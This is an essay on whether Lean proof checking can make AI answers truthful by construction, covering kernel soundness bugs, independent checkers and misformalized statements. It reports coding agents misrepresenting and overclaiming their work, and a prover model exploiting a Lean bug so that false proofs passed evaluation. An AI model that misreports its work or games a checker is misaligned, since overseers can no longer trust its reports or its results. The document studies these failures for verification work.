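# Machine-checked proofs as a guarantee of honest answers: what a proof checker rules out, what it lets through, and how far the method extends

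## What would it mean for an AI system to be honest by construction?

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs. Someone writes a claim and an argument for it in a formal language, and the program checks each inference and either accepts the argument or reports an error. Mathematicians and software engineers have long used proof assistants to catch their own mistakes. Checking matters much more now that AI systems have started writing the arguments, because a language model writes wrong proofs as fluently as right ones, so a reader cannot tell them apart by tone.

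We could stop an AI system from asserting false theorems by letting it release a claim only with a proof that the checker has accepted. People might call such a system "honest by construction", meaning that the property comes from the system's design and doesn't depend on the model inside it behaving well. But "honest" may not be the right word for that property.

The best-known case so far dates from November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that he published roughly 17 million lines of code in a language called Lean rather than a proof a person could read, and that a day later the non-profit that develops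 Lean said it had run the code through the checker and had "full confidence" in the proof. Alpöge also wrote a four-page note about the argument, but he conceded in it that his account of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He pointed doubters to the code instead of asking them to trust his own understanding or Claude's word.

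### Propose and check

De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, describes it in *Lean* as both a programming language and a proof assistant, so people write programs, statements and proofs in the same notation. Its kernel, the small part that checks every inference, is a couple of thousand lines of code, according to the lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*. Most mathematics in Lean builds on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved theorems. In July 2026 it held 283,067 theorems and 134,678 definitions, according to the same notes.

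The system starts with a formal statement, which is a claim written in Lean's language together with all the definitions it uses. A person can supply the statement, or the model can translate it from an ordinary sentence. The model then looks for a proof by proposing a next step, or sometimes a whole proof. Lean runs each proposal and returns either an error or a description of what remains to prove, and a search procedure uses that result to choose what to try next. This can take thousands of attempts. When the search finds a complete proof, the kernel checks it again from the start. If the kernel accepts it, the system releases the statement and the proof as a pair, and the statement counts as a checked theorem. If the kernel never accepts a proof, the system releases nothing.

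This works because proofs are hard to find and easy to check. A clever but unreliable system can search for them. Even if the model hallucinates, the search code is full of bugs, or someone trained the model to deceive, the kernel still rejects a bad proof. Harmonic, an AI company, already offers a prover called Aristotle that returns a Lean file only when the file passes this check.

Here is a small example, the fact that every prime number greater than 2 is odd.

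```lean
theorem odd_of_prime (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h : 2 < p) : Odd p :=
  hp.odd_of_ne_two h.ne'
```

Everything before the sign `:=` is the statement, apart from the name `odd_of_prime`, which is only a label. The statement is that if a natural number `p` is prime (assumption `hp`) and greater than 2 (assumption `h`), then `p` is odd. The words `Prime` and `Odd` have the meanings given in Mathlib's definitions. The second line is the proof. It applies Mathlib's theorem that a prime other than 2 is odd, using the facts that `p` is prime and that `p` is not 2 (which follows from 2 being less than `p`). Lean reports no error, which means that it accepts the proof.

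Now delete the assumption `(h : 2 < p)`. The statement becomes "every prime is odd", which is false, since 2 is prime. The proof line stops working at once, and no other line will work in its place, however capable the model and however persuasive the explanation it writes alongside. (This takes for granted that the kernel has no exploitable bug and that the proof uses no false axiom, an axiom being a statement that a proof may use without proving it.)

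### How training for honesty differs

The usual way to get honest answers from a language model is to train for them. Human or automatic graders score the model's answers, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. If training goes well, the model makes false claims less often, but nothing in this process stops the remaining ones from reaching the reader.

How often that happens depends on the task, and for some tasks the rate is high. Researchers at Tara Research, Mila and Cohere measured it for coding agents (models that open files and run commands on their own) in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). They asked agents to review a set of files, then compared each final report with the log of the agent's actions. They tested eight proprietary models in their makers' own command-line tools and four open-weight models in a common set-up. In 67.9%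 of runs, the agent left some files unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report misled the user by either claiming a complete review or not mentioning the gap; the rate for individual models ranged from 59% to 96%. Together, the two overall figures imply that about 55% of all runs produced a misleading report. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read every file.

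Rates like these can fall a long way from one model to the next. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the older model GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra, and was ten times as likely not to mention that a search tool required for a task was missing. OpenAI picked the coding tasks to provoke such behaviour, so the ratio is more informative than the absolute rates. It attributes Astra's better overall conduct to changes throughout training. But Astra still misrepresented some of its work, and OpenAI cautions that a test with no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

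Honesty training is also only as good as the grader's ability to detect false reports, which the training was supposed to make unnecessary. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examines 339 claims that agents admitted were inaccurate or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated success, though the figure covers only cases users caught and doesn't measure how often agents misreport. The paper points out that an evaluator who credits a stated accomplishment without checking the records rewards the report rather than the work, and that training on such an evaluator's scores may reinforce misreporting.

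A proof checker does not have this problem, because it examines the work itself. A model that proposes a thousand broken proofs for every sound one is slow and expensive, but the checker still accepts no false theorems. However, it can check only what someone can state as a theorem. "I have reviewed all the files" is a claim about what an agent did on a computer, and no proof in Mathlib can confirm or refute it. Training acts, however imperfectly, on everything a model might write, including claims like this one.

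### Truth, belief, lies and misleading

In everyday use "honest" covers several things that come apart once the speaker is a machine. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate two of them. A system is truthful if whatever it states is true. It is honest if whatever it states, it believes. In symbols, with $S$ ranging over statements:

$$\text{Truthful: } \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S))$$

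$$\text{Honest: } \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S))$$

A stranger who sincerely gives you the wrong directions is honest but not truthful. If he tries to send you the wrong way, but has the map upside down and sends you the right way, he has told you the truth dishonestly. A system that states only what it believes will state only what is true if it is also what Evans and colleagues call undeluded, meaning that it believes only what is true.

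They recommend holding AI systems to truthfulness, for reasons directly relevant to proof checkers. Testing honesty requires finding out what the system believes, and a developer who wanted to get away with lies could build a system too opaque for anyone to do so. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly describes honesty as "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true. If training rewards a system both for honesty and for saying some convenient falsehood, the system could also earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. A test of truth avoids both problems because it depends only on the statement and the world.

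Among people, a lie is usually an intentional falsehood that the speaker does not believe. This definition is hard to apply to a system whose beliefs and intentions are in doubt, so Evans and colleagues define an AI's lie as a false statement that some process has strongly optimised for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards making it true. A lie is false under both definitions, so a system that releases only true statements releases no lies, whatever the model believed or wanted.

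A filter that blocks false statements would not stop an agent from misleading someone with true ones. Suppose a user asks an agent to review forty files, and the agent opens three, finds nothing wrong and reports, "I found no defects in the code I reviewed." The report is true, but the user comes away believing that the agent checked all forty, since that was the request and the report mentions no shortfall. The philosopher Paul Grice called what a speaker conveys without stating it "implicature." The overclaiming study counts this kind of omission as misleading, along with false claims of a complete review, and the damage to a user who relies on the report may well be the same.

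What Evans and colleagues call "broad truthfulness" includes not misleading people with true statements, being clear and informative, and being open about the limits of one's knowledge. They set it aside as too vague to enforce and settle on a narrow version, which requires only that the system avoid stating falsehoods. The narrow version ignores why the system made a statement and how any particular listener reacts to it, and it almost never requires the system to volunteer information.

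### Truthful within one language

The propose-and-check arrangement delivers narrow truthfulness in an unusually strict form. Evans and colleagues consider perfect truthfulness impossible in practice for ordinary speech. Because society often does not know which statements are false, and the system often could not have known either, they would penalise only "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that the system could feasibly have recognised as such. Neither concession is necessary for a checked theorem. The proof establishes that the theorem is true even if nobody knew beforehand, so there is no need to ask what the system could reasonably have known.

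A proof checker takes no account of what the model believes. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading the internal states of language models, makes the general point that whatever a truthful model asserts must be correct, whether or not the model believes it. This hardly matters in ordinary conversation. Evans and colleagues can say that a fully truthful system is almost guaranteed to be honest, presumably because a system that talks freely could not keep saying true things without having mostly true beliefs and voicing them. That connection breaks when a checker decides which outputs are released. The model may rate a conjecture as probably false, find a proof of it during the search, and release a true theorem that goes against its own estimate. Even a program that strung symbols together at random until the checker accepted something would be perfectly truthful, though it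 would have nothing anyone would call a belief.

So "honest by construction" strictly means "truthful by construction, within one language". The guarantee covers formal statements, but not the ordinary-language title, summary or explanation that comes with a checked theorem and that most readers will read instead. It also does not ensure that the system will say much. As Evans and colleagues note, a system that makes no statements trivially satisfies their definitions. A prover that never finds a proof satisfies them in the same way.

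### Two gaps

The kernel does not settle whether a formal statement means what its reader takes it to mean. It checks that the proof proves the statement, so a statement that differs in meaning from the informal claim it stands for will still pass if it has a valid proof. But the method does reduce how much a person has to examine. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is short but has a proof hundreds of pages long that few people could audit. With a Lean proof, a person need only check that the short Lean statement says the same thing as the informal theorem. The essay also warns that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof at all.

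In the Riemann case, both the proof and the statement were checked. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean developers and the Mathlib Initiative, which runs projects around the Mathlib library, certified that "both the statement and the proof" were correct. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools checked the statement by comparing the theorem in Alpöge's code with the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, and the two matched. This was a favourable case because the problem is famous and a formal version of it was in a public library where any mathematician could inspect it. Someone who asks an AI system their own question will usually have no such reference copy, and may have only the system's translation to go by.

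The other gap is that a true statement can mislead. Say a company asks whether an algorithm will schedule its jobs well on ten machines, and the system returns a checked theorem that the algorithm is optimal on two. Even if the theorem is true and its formal version is perfectly faithful, the company may get the wrong idea, because the system chose which truth to prove and did not mention the case of ten machines. If a system answers in ordinary language, the company can ask a follow-up question, such as whether a trusted third party would judge the earlier statement misleading. Evans and colleagues call this truthfulness amplification. A system that can release only checked theorems cannot answer such a question, because the question is not about mathematics. If the system answers in prose instead, the kernel does not check the answer, and the company must trust the model again.

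## What does a proof checker guarantee, and what does the guarantee rest on?

A checked theorem is true on one condition, which is that the axioms behind its proof are true. Write $S$ for the formal statement, $A$ for the axioms and $p$ for the proof. If the checker works correctly and accepts $p$ as a proof of $S$ from $A$, then $S$ follows from $A$ by the rules of the logic, which logicians write as $A \vdash S$. Those rules preserve truth, so

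$$A \vdash S \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{for every structure } M,\ \text{if } M \models A \text{ then } M \models S$$

Here $M \models S$ means that $S$ holds in the structure $M$, where a structure is a collection of objects together with a meaning for every symbol in the statement. For example, the axioms of group theory require an associative operation with an identity and inverses. A proof from these axioms that each element has only one inverse applies to every group, including the integers under addition, the rotations of a cube, and groups that nobody has thought of yet.

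A model of Lean is a structure that satisfies the axioms and also interprets the rest of the language, including the built-in rules for defining new types. Those rules account for much of Lean's strength. In the usual interpretation, types are sets and propositions are either true or false.

### The three standard axioms

Mathlib's theorems use at most three axioms beyond the built-in rules:

```lean
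axiom propext {a b : Prop} : (a ↔ b) → a = b
axiom Quot.sound {α : Sort u} {r : α → α → Prop} {a b : α} :
  r a b → Quot.mk r a = Quot.mk r b
axiom Classical.choice {α : Sort u} : Nonempty α → α
```

`propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, so a proof may replace one with the other anywhere. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related things as equal. On a clock, for example, numbers that differ by a multiple of 12, such as 1 and 13, represent the same hour, and this axiom makes those hours equal. It also implies that two functions are equal if they give the same output for every input. `Classical.choice` produces an element of any type that has at least one, without giving a method for finding it. Together with the other two, it implies that every proposition is either true or false, which allows proof by contradiction.

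Anyone can add a fourth axiom, and the kernel will use it without complaint.

```lean
axiom bad : (0 : ℕ) = 1

theorem every_prime_odd (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) : Odd p :=
  absurd bad (by decide)
```

Lean accepts this proof of the false statement that every prime is odd. The kernel is working correctly, because every statement follows from `bad`. But no structure satisfies `bad`, so the guarantee applies to nothing. The command `#print axioms every_prime_odd` lists the axioms that the proof uses, including `bad`. A reader who sees only "accepted" knows that $S$ follows from some $A$, but needs this list to find out what $A$ is.

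### Why consistency is an assumption

The same problem would arise if the three standard axioms contradicted each other or the built-in rules. Nobody can rule this out with a proof in Lean from those axioms alone. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) shows that a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a computer could list its axioms. Such a proof would therefore show that Lean is inconsistent.

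Lean's consistency can be proved from stronger assumptions. *Lean4Lean* (2024), a paper on a Lean checker written in Lean, cites a 2019 proof by the logician Mario Carneiro. He interprets Lean inside ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, extended with "inaccessible cardinals", which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. The proof still relies on the assumption that this extended set theory is consistent.

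Mathematicians have decent reasons to accept this assumption. They have worked in ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction, and set theorists have spent much of that time studying assumptions far stronger than inaccessible cardinals to find where they become inconsistent. The axioms also fit an intuitive picture in which sets are built in stages from simpler sets. Most ordinary theorems need only a small part of this strength, so they would probably survive if someone had to weaken the axioms. None of this proves the assumption, but a paper proof in a journal rests on nearly the same one.

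For some theorems, Lean's consistency is enough to guarantee that a checked proof has a true conclusion. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is a whole number greater than 2. If there were a counterexample, Lean could verify it by arithmetic and so prove the theorem false. A consistent system cannot also prove it true, so if Lean is consistent, a checked proof of the theorem means that no counterexample exists among the ordinary whole numbers.

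Consistency does not guarantee that a program eventually stops when a theory proves that it does. If we add the axiom "$T$ is inconsistent" to a consistent theory $T$, the enlarged theory is still consistent by Gödel's theorem. But it proves the false claim that a program searching for a contradiction in $T$ will eventually find one. For claims like this, the axioms have to be true of the ordinary whole numbers. Lean meets this condition for anyone who accepts its set-theoretic interpretation.

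### Why a small kernel helps

The guarantee assumes that the checker works correctly. In "How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof" (1998), the computer scientist Robert Pollack recommends checking a proof with a simple program that the reader has reason to trust. This program need not be the large system that produced the proof.

A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if it writes out its proofs in enough detail for a small, independent program to check them. The criterion is named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who started the proof-checking project Automath in the late 1960s.

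Lean source code leaves out most of that detail. A program called the elaborator fills it in, runs commands that search for pieces of the proof, and passes the kernel a complete version with every inference present. In Rute's *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum, Niels Voss describes the elaborator as buggy but notes that the kernel should catch the incorrect proofs that get past it. A bug in the elaborator therefore usually causes a proof to fail rather than a false theorem to be accepted. The kernel is also small enough for one person to read in full and for someone else to write a second version from scratch.

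However, the software around the kernel can do harm in other ways, because it controls what is sent to the kernel and reports the kernel's result to the user. A Lean file can also contain programs that run in the same memory as the kernel while Lean processes the file, and these programs can't be trusted if the file's author can't be.

The kernel is a compiled program, so it depends on a compiler, code that manages memory and a library for arithmetic with large numbers. *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), release notes from Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, describes repairs to two of these. Under rare conditions, on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory, a memory fault could have led the kernel to accept a contradiction. Older versions of the arithmetic library could give wrong results in unusual cases.

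Lean also offers a shortcut that relies much more heavily on the compiler. A proof can run a compiled program and take its output as an axiom, without the kernel checking the calculation. Voss lists several discussions in which people used this shortcut to prove a contradiction. Harmonic used it in its 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad proofs, so Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, reviewed each use by hand and concluded that the uses were fine, if a bit scary.

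A bug outside the kernel can let an invalid proof pass the checker. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a very short "checked" proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its write-up, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), attributes the result to a bug in a low-level function for cutting up text. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the developers fixed it in the next one.

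Hardware can fail too, since memory chips occasionally flip a bit. This is the easiest worry to deal with, because the same error is very unlikely to recur when someone repeats the check on another machine.

### False proofs that passed

In April 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes Lean proofs, along with a paper that included some of its successes. A forum member, Wang Jingting, noticed that some of the proofs were false. According to Voss, the model had exploited a bug in Lean 4.9.0, released the previous summer. When a search command failed, Lean sometimes filled the gap with a placeholder and gave no warning.

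The placeholder acts as an axiom that proves anything. The kernel's result was therefore strictly correct, since each statement did follow from the axioms used, and the fault was in Lean's output to the user. A list of the axioms would have exposed the problem. The model found the bug while its makers were using Lean to judge it. Voss recalls that Lean's developers had already removed the bug by accident in version 4.13.0, before anyone noticed that the model had exploited it.

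The May 2025 bug was in the kernel itself. Carneiro found it while developing lean4lean, the checker described in the paper, and the developers patched it. He found it by writing the same rules a second time in order to prove things about them, not because anyone had noticed a false theorem.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an incorrect disproof of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1.

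skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post on the forum Tildes, reproduces much of the Lean developers' own account. The kernel had failed to check one part of a certain kind of type definition. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers pushed a repair an hour later and released new versions. They describe the problem as a bug in the implementation, not a flaw in the theory behind Lean. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the release note for the repair, warns that the bug could have yielded a proof of any theorem at all.

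That bug was one of several that summer. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) reports a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found a few days earlier with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), released on August 10, labels five of its repairs as soundness fixes, meaning that each bug could have let a false proof through. Hulin's and Kumar's bugs were among the five. The August 21 release repaired at least two more. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported one of these using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then built two different false proofs from it.

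According to *Lean4Lean*, nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history. The Lean 4 kernel does more, partly for speed. It includes fast arithmetic and direct support for more complicated type definitions, and the Collatz bug was in the code for those definitions. Some other proof assistants build such definitions outside the kernel from simpler principles, so a mistake there can't produce a false theorem. But Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz affair, notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants too.

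How much these failures should worry a reader of a checked theorem depends on who wrote the proof. An ordinary user could hardly have hit the Collatz bug by accident, because the elaborator would have caught the bad definition first. The file had to send the definition directly to the kernel. A mathematician's honest mistakes almost never look like this. In Rute's thread, Timothy Chow distinguishes several kinds of adversary, including an AI model that has no malicious intent but is good at finding and exploiting subtle bugs.

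That description closely fits the propose-and-check arrangement. If the model proposes a file that triggers a bug in the checker before it finds a sound proof, the search will stop there. A more capable model is more likely to find such a file. But the same models are also finding these bugs for the developers, who fix them quickly once they know about them.

### Checking the proof again

The simplest defence is to export the finished proof and check it somewhere else. The export is a plain text file containing definitions, statements and completed proofs, but not the programs that ran while Lean was producing them. Breitner (2026), a Lean developer, describes checking such files as "a nice safe walled garden", where the only question is whether the proof in the file is good.

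Exporting a proof protects against deceptive code in the original file, but not against a false proof that exploits an error in how the kernel applies the rules. Of the five soundness bugs repaired on August 10, three did not affect people who re-checked exported proofs with Comparator, the developers' tool for untrusted proofs. The other two, including the Collatz bug, did affect them unless they also used an external checker.

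An independent kernel is meant to catch these. Chris Bailey's nanoda is written in the programming language Rust, and lean4lean is written in Lean. *Lean4Lean* reports that lean4lean can check all of Mathlib and runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. If two checkers disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug, and developers can use that proof to look for it.

The benefit depends on how far the checkers' mistakes are related. For an invalid proof and checkers $K_1$ and $K_2$,

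$$P(\text{both accept}) = P(K_1 \text{ accepts}) \times P(K_2 \text{ accepts} \mid K_1 \text{ accepts})$$

A second checker helps enormously when the mistakes are unrelated, because the last factor is then small, but the factor is close to 1 and the second checker adds almost nothing when both programs contain the same mistake. Hindustan Times takes the optimistic view that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. That is reasonable for programming slips, but two kinds of exception appeared in the summer of 2026.

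Kumar's disproof passed both the official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda. nanoda did check the part that the official kernel missed, but the old copy had an unrelated bug, and the file exploited both bugs. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug shortly before, and the current version already had the fix. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the report. lean4lean would have been little help, because this part of its code was ported from the official kernel, along with the bug. All three checkers, with nanoda a week out of date, might well have accepted a false theorem.

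In August, a single mistake led both the official kernel and nanoda to accept a false proof. Both mishandled the check for whether an expression is a proposition. The developers believe that lean4lean does not have this bug. The up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the false proof in July, and lean4lean would probably have rejected the one in August. Nobody could have known in advance which checker to trust, which is a good reason to run several with different histories.

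Shared mistakes are not rare among newer checkers either. Lean FRO's *Lean Kernel Arena* runs independent checkers on a common set of tests, and in late November 2026 it had 36 entries, some of them variants of the same program. The tests included 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean rejected all 97, but six entries, apparently from four separate projects, accepted the same invalid proof. Even the perfect scores offer limited reassurance, because the tests cover only mistakes that somebody has already thought of.

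### Checkers with proofs of their own

Adding checkers does not help if every author has misread a rule in the same way. A proof about the checker can help, because it covers every input and not just the ones that people thought to test. Its general form is

$$\forall f\,(\text{accepts}(f) \Rightarrow \text{valid}(f))$$

where $f$ is any proof file. Such proofs were still missing at the start of 2026. POPL's *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026), the abstract of a talk at a programming-languages conference in January, warns that nobody yet completely understood Lean's theory and that nobody had formalized the proof of its soundness. By November there were two checkers, con-leche in Lean and con-ron in Rust, for which, Mint reports, formal proofs establish that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The Lean developers and the Mathlib Initiative used both on the Riemann Hypothesis.

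How much this adds depends on the definition of "valid". If it means "follows from Lean's rules as written down", the proof rules out programming errors but not mistakes in those rules. If it means "true in the set-theoretic interpretation", the proof also shows that the rules are sound. By Gödel's theorem, a proof of this stronger claim must either assume something beyond Lean's own axioms or cover only part of Lean. According to Mint, the developers present the proofs as an answer to concerns about flaws in Lean's underlying logic, which suggests that they mean the stronger claim.

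In the Arena, con-leche and con-ron apparently declined 3 of the invalid proofs and 6 of the 150 valid ones, and decided the rest correctly. One of the valid developments they declined is named after Cedar, Amazon's language for access policies. A checker that declines what it doesn't support keeps its guarantee, and little is lost in practice, since both checkers accept all of Mathlib.

Checking the correctness proof with Lean's kernel is circular, because a kernel bug could let a false proof through. But the risk is smaller than with an untrusted model, which can produce a new file for every theorem and aim each one at a bug. The correctness proof is one public file that anyone can examine and run through other checkers, and the people who wrote it had no evident reason to aim it at a bug. Nanoda, lean4lean and the official kernel all accept con-leche, a large export in the Arena's tests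 that is presumably the checker with its correctness proof.

So a verified checker protects against the mistake that nanoda shared with the official kernel in August, provided its specification is right. But as Rute (2025) pointed out when calling for a standard checker after the DeepSeek affair, users should trust even a formally verified checker only as far as they trust the full stack it runs on. con-leche is a Lean program, so it could be exposed to faults like August's memory bug in Lean's runtime system. con-ron runs without that system, but it still relies on a compiler for its Rust code.

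## How can a checked theorem say something other than it seems to say?

Even if the axioms are true and the kernel has no bugs, a reader who knows that the formal statement is true can still be wrong about what it means. For this reason, Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, separates two questions, "Is it a theorem?" and "What theorem is it?" A machine can answer only the first, which is about formal objects. To answer the second, someone has to compare a formal statement with an informal idea, and Pollack leaves that comparison to the reader's own understanding.

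A formal statement is faithful if it means the same thing as the informal claim it stands for. Otherwise it is a misformalization, and even a very small slip can cause one.

### Small slips that change the theorem

Say someone wants to prove a fact about triangles with sides $a$, $b$ and $c$. Any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, so the hypotheses should include $c < a + b$ and its two counterparts. Here the author has written all three inequalities the wrong way round:

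```lean
theorem equilateral (a b c : ℝ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c)
    (h₁ : a + b < c) (h₂ : b + c < a) (h₃ : c + a < b) : a = b ∧ b = c := by
  exfalso; linarith
```

Lean accepts this, and someone could publish it under the title "Every triangle is equilateral". The theorem is that if three positive numbers satisfy these inequalities, they are equal. But no positive numbers do, since adding `h₁` and `h₂` gives $2b < 0$. The command `exfalso` sets the conclusion aside and `linarith` finds the contradiction among the hypotheses, so the same proof would work for any conclusion. A theorem like this is vacuous. It resembles the proof from the false axiom `bad`, but here the contradiction won't show up in a list of axioms, because it is in the theorem's hypotheses.

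A missing hypothesis tends to do the opposite and make the statement false. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, describe an automatic translation of the theorem that a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there. (Uniform continuity means that, for any permitted error in the output, one limit on the error in the input works across the whole interval.) The translation lost the condition that the interval is closed. In Lean the result would look something like this:

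```lean
theorem unif_cont (a b : ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ) (hf : ContinuousOn f (Set.Ioo a b)) :
    UniformContinuousOn f (Set.Ioo a b)
```

`Set.Ioo a b` is the interval without its endpoints, and `Set.Icc a b` includes them. The function $1/x$ between 0 and 1 is a counterexample, because it becomes steeper without limit near 0. No valid proof exists, so the checker protects the reader here.

An added hypothesis is more dangerous, and it can be as inconspicuous as the choice of a type:

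```lean
theorem le_sq (x : ℕ) : x ≤ x ^ 2
```

This is true because `ℕ` is the type of natural numbers, and no natural number is larger than its square. If the original claim was about all real numbers, it was false, since $1/2$ is larger than its square, but the reader now has a checked theorem that appears to support it.

A proof of the formal statement $F$ also settles the intended claim $I$ if $F$ is at least as strong, meaning that $F \Rightarrow I$. Dropping a hypothesis strengthens a statement, so either it becomes false and the search for a proof fails, or it stays true and the reader gets more than they asked for. Adding a hypothesis weakens a statement and often makes it easier to prove.

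The order of "for every" and "there exists" matters for the same reason. A sequence is bounded above if there is one number $M$ that no term exceeds. With the two phrases swapped, every sequence passes:

```lean
theorem bounded (a : ℕ → ℝ) : ∀ n, ∃ M, a n ≤ M :=
  fun n => ⟨a n, le_rfl⟩
```

Each term only has to be at most some number, which can differ from term to term, so the proof uses the term itself as that number. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … satisfies this without being bounded. Mohammad and Sheikh report a quantifier swap in an automatic translation of the Banach–Steinhaus theorem, whose conclusion is that a single bound covers a whole family of operators.

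A wrong connective can leave a conclusion with no content. The first theorem in Lean above was that every prime greater than 2 is odd. This one looks like its refutation:

```lean
theorem even_prime : ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime → Even p ∧ 2 < p :=
  ⟨9, by norm_num⟩
```

The author should have joined `p.Prime` to the rest with "and" (`∧`), but used "if … then" (`→`). The theorem is only that some number, if it is prime, is even and greater than 2. The proof uses 9, which isn't prime and so doesn't have to be even.

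Questions that ask for an answer have a further weakness. Suppose the task is to find every natural number $n$ for which $n + 1$ divides $n^2 + 1$. A translation might ask for a set that contains exactly the solutions:

```lean
theorem find_all : ∃ S : Set ℕ, ∀ n, n ∈ S ↔ n + 1 ∣ n ^ 2 + 1 :=
  ⟨{n | n + 1 ∣ n ^ 2 + 1}, fun _ => Iff.rfl⟩
```

The proof's answer is "the set of numbers for which $n + 1$ divides $n^2 + 1$", which only restates the question. A useful theorem would end in `n = 0 ∨ n = 1`. But someone has to work out that answer before writing the statement, so a prover given the statement has an easier task than a student given the question.

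### Conventions that differ from ordinary mathematics

In Lean a function must return a value for every input of the right type. Real division accepts any two real numbers, so Mathlib's developers had to give $1/0$ some value, and they chose 0. Subtraction of natural numbers has to return a natural number, so it stops at 0. Lean also counts 0 as a natural number, which many textbooks do not. All of the following are therefore checked theorems:

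```lean
example : (3 : ℕ) - 5 = 0 := rfl
example : ((3 - 5 : ℕ) : ℤ) = 0 := by simp
example : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by simp⟩
example : ∃ a b c n : ℕ, 2 < n ∧ a ^ n + b ^ n = c ^ n :=
  ⟨0, 1, 1, 3, by norm_num⟩
```

The second line converts the result to an integer too late, because Lean has already subtracted in the natural numbers. Mohammad and Sheikh treat such type conversions as one of four main classes of error. The third line is false in ordinary mathematics, since no number has the reciprocal 0.

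None of this makes Lean inconsistent. The rules that fail at zero include a hypothesis that excludes it. For example, $(a / b) \cdot b = a$ requires $b \neq 0$. But a reader who doesn't know the conventions will misread statements that depend on them. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) audits five collections of Lean problems used to test AI provers. Its list of defects includes these hazards, along with vacuous theorems, missing hypotheses and problems that became easier in translation.

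The last line is only the equation $0^3 + 1^3 = 1^3$. It looks like a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, but the theorem excludes zero. If a translation omits "positive", nobody can prove the resulting statement, but a system may well prove its negation and would then release a checked theorem that appears to refute a true claim.

### Three versions of the extreme value theorem

Mohammad and Sheikh illustrate the problem with the claim "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." For sets of real numbers, compact means closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints. Without the endpoints the claim would fail, because the function $f(x) = x$ then comes as close as you like to 1 and never reaches it. They give three Lean versions, which look like this with the shared parts moved to the top:

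```lean
variable {K : Set ℝ} {f : ℝ → ℝ}

theorem evt_A (hK : IsCompact K) (hf : ContinuousOn f K) (hne : K.Nonempty) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x

theorem evt_B (hK : IsCompact K) (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x

theorem evt_C (hK : IsCompact K) (hf : ContinuousOn f K) (hne : K.Nonempty) :
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

In `evt_A`, $K$ is compact and nonempty, and $f$ is continuous on $K$. The conclusion is that at some point $x$ in $K$, $f$ is at least as large as at every other point of $K$. This is the extreme value theorem, and its proof is not trivial. One proof takes a sequence of points in $K$ whose values approach the least upper bound of $f$ on $K$, uses compactness to find a subsequence that converges to a point of $K$, and uses continuity to show that $f$ reaches the bound there.

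`evt_B` lacks the hypothesis that $K$ is non-empty. The empty set is compact and every function is continuous on it, but it doesn't contain the point that the conclusion requires, so `evt_B` is false. It is still the more literal translation, because the English sentence doesn't say that $K$ is non-empty either. Mathematicians exclude the empty set without thinking about it. A faithful translation may therefore have to include a condition that nobody wrote down.

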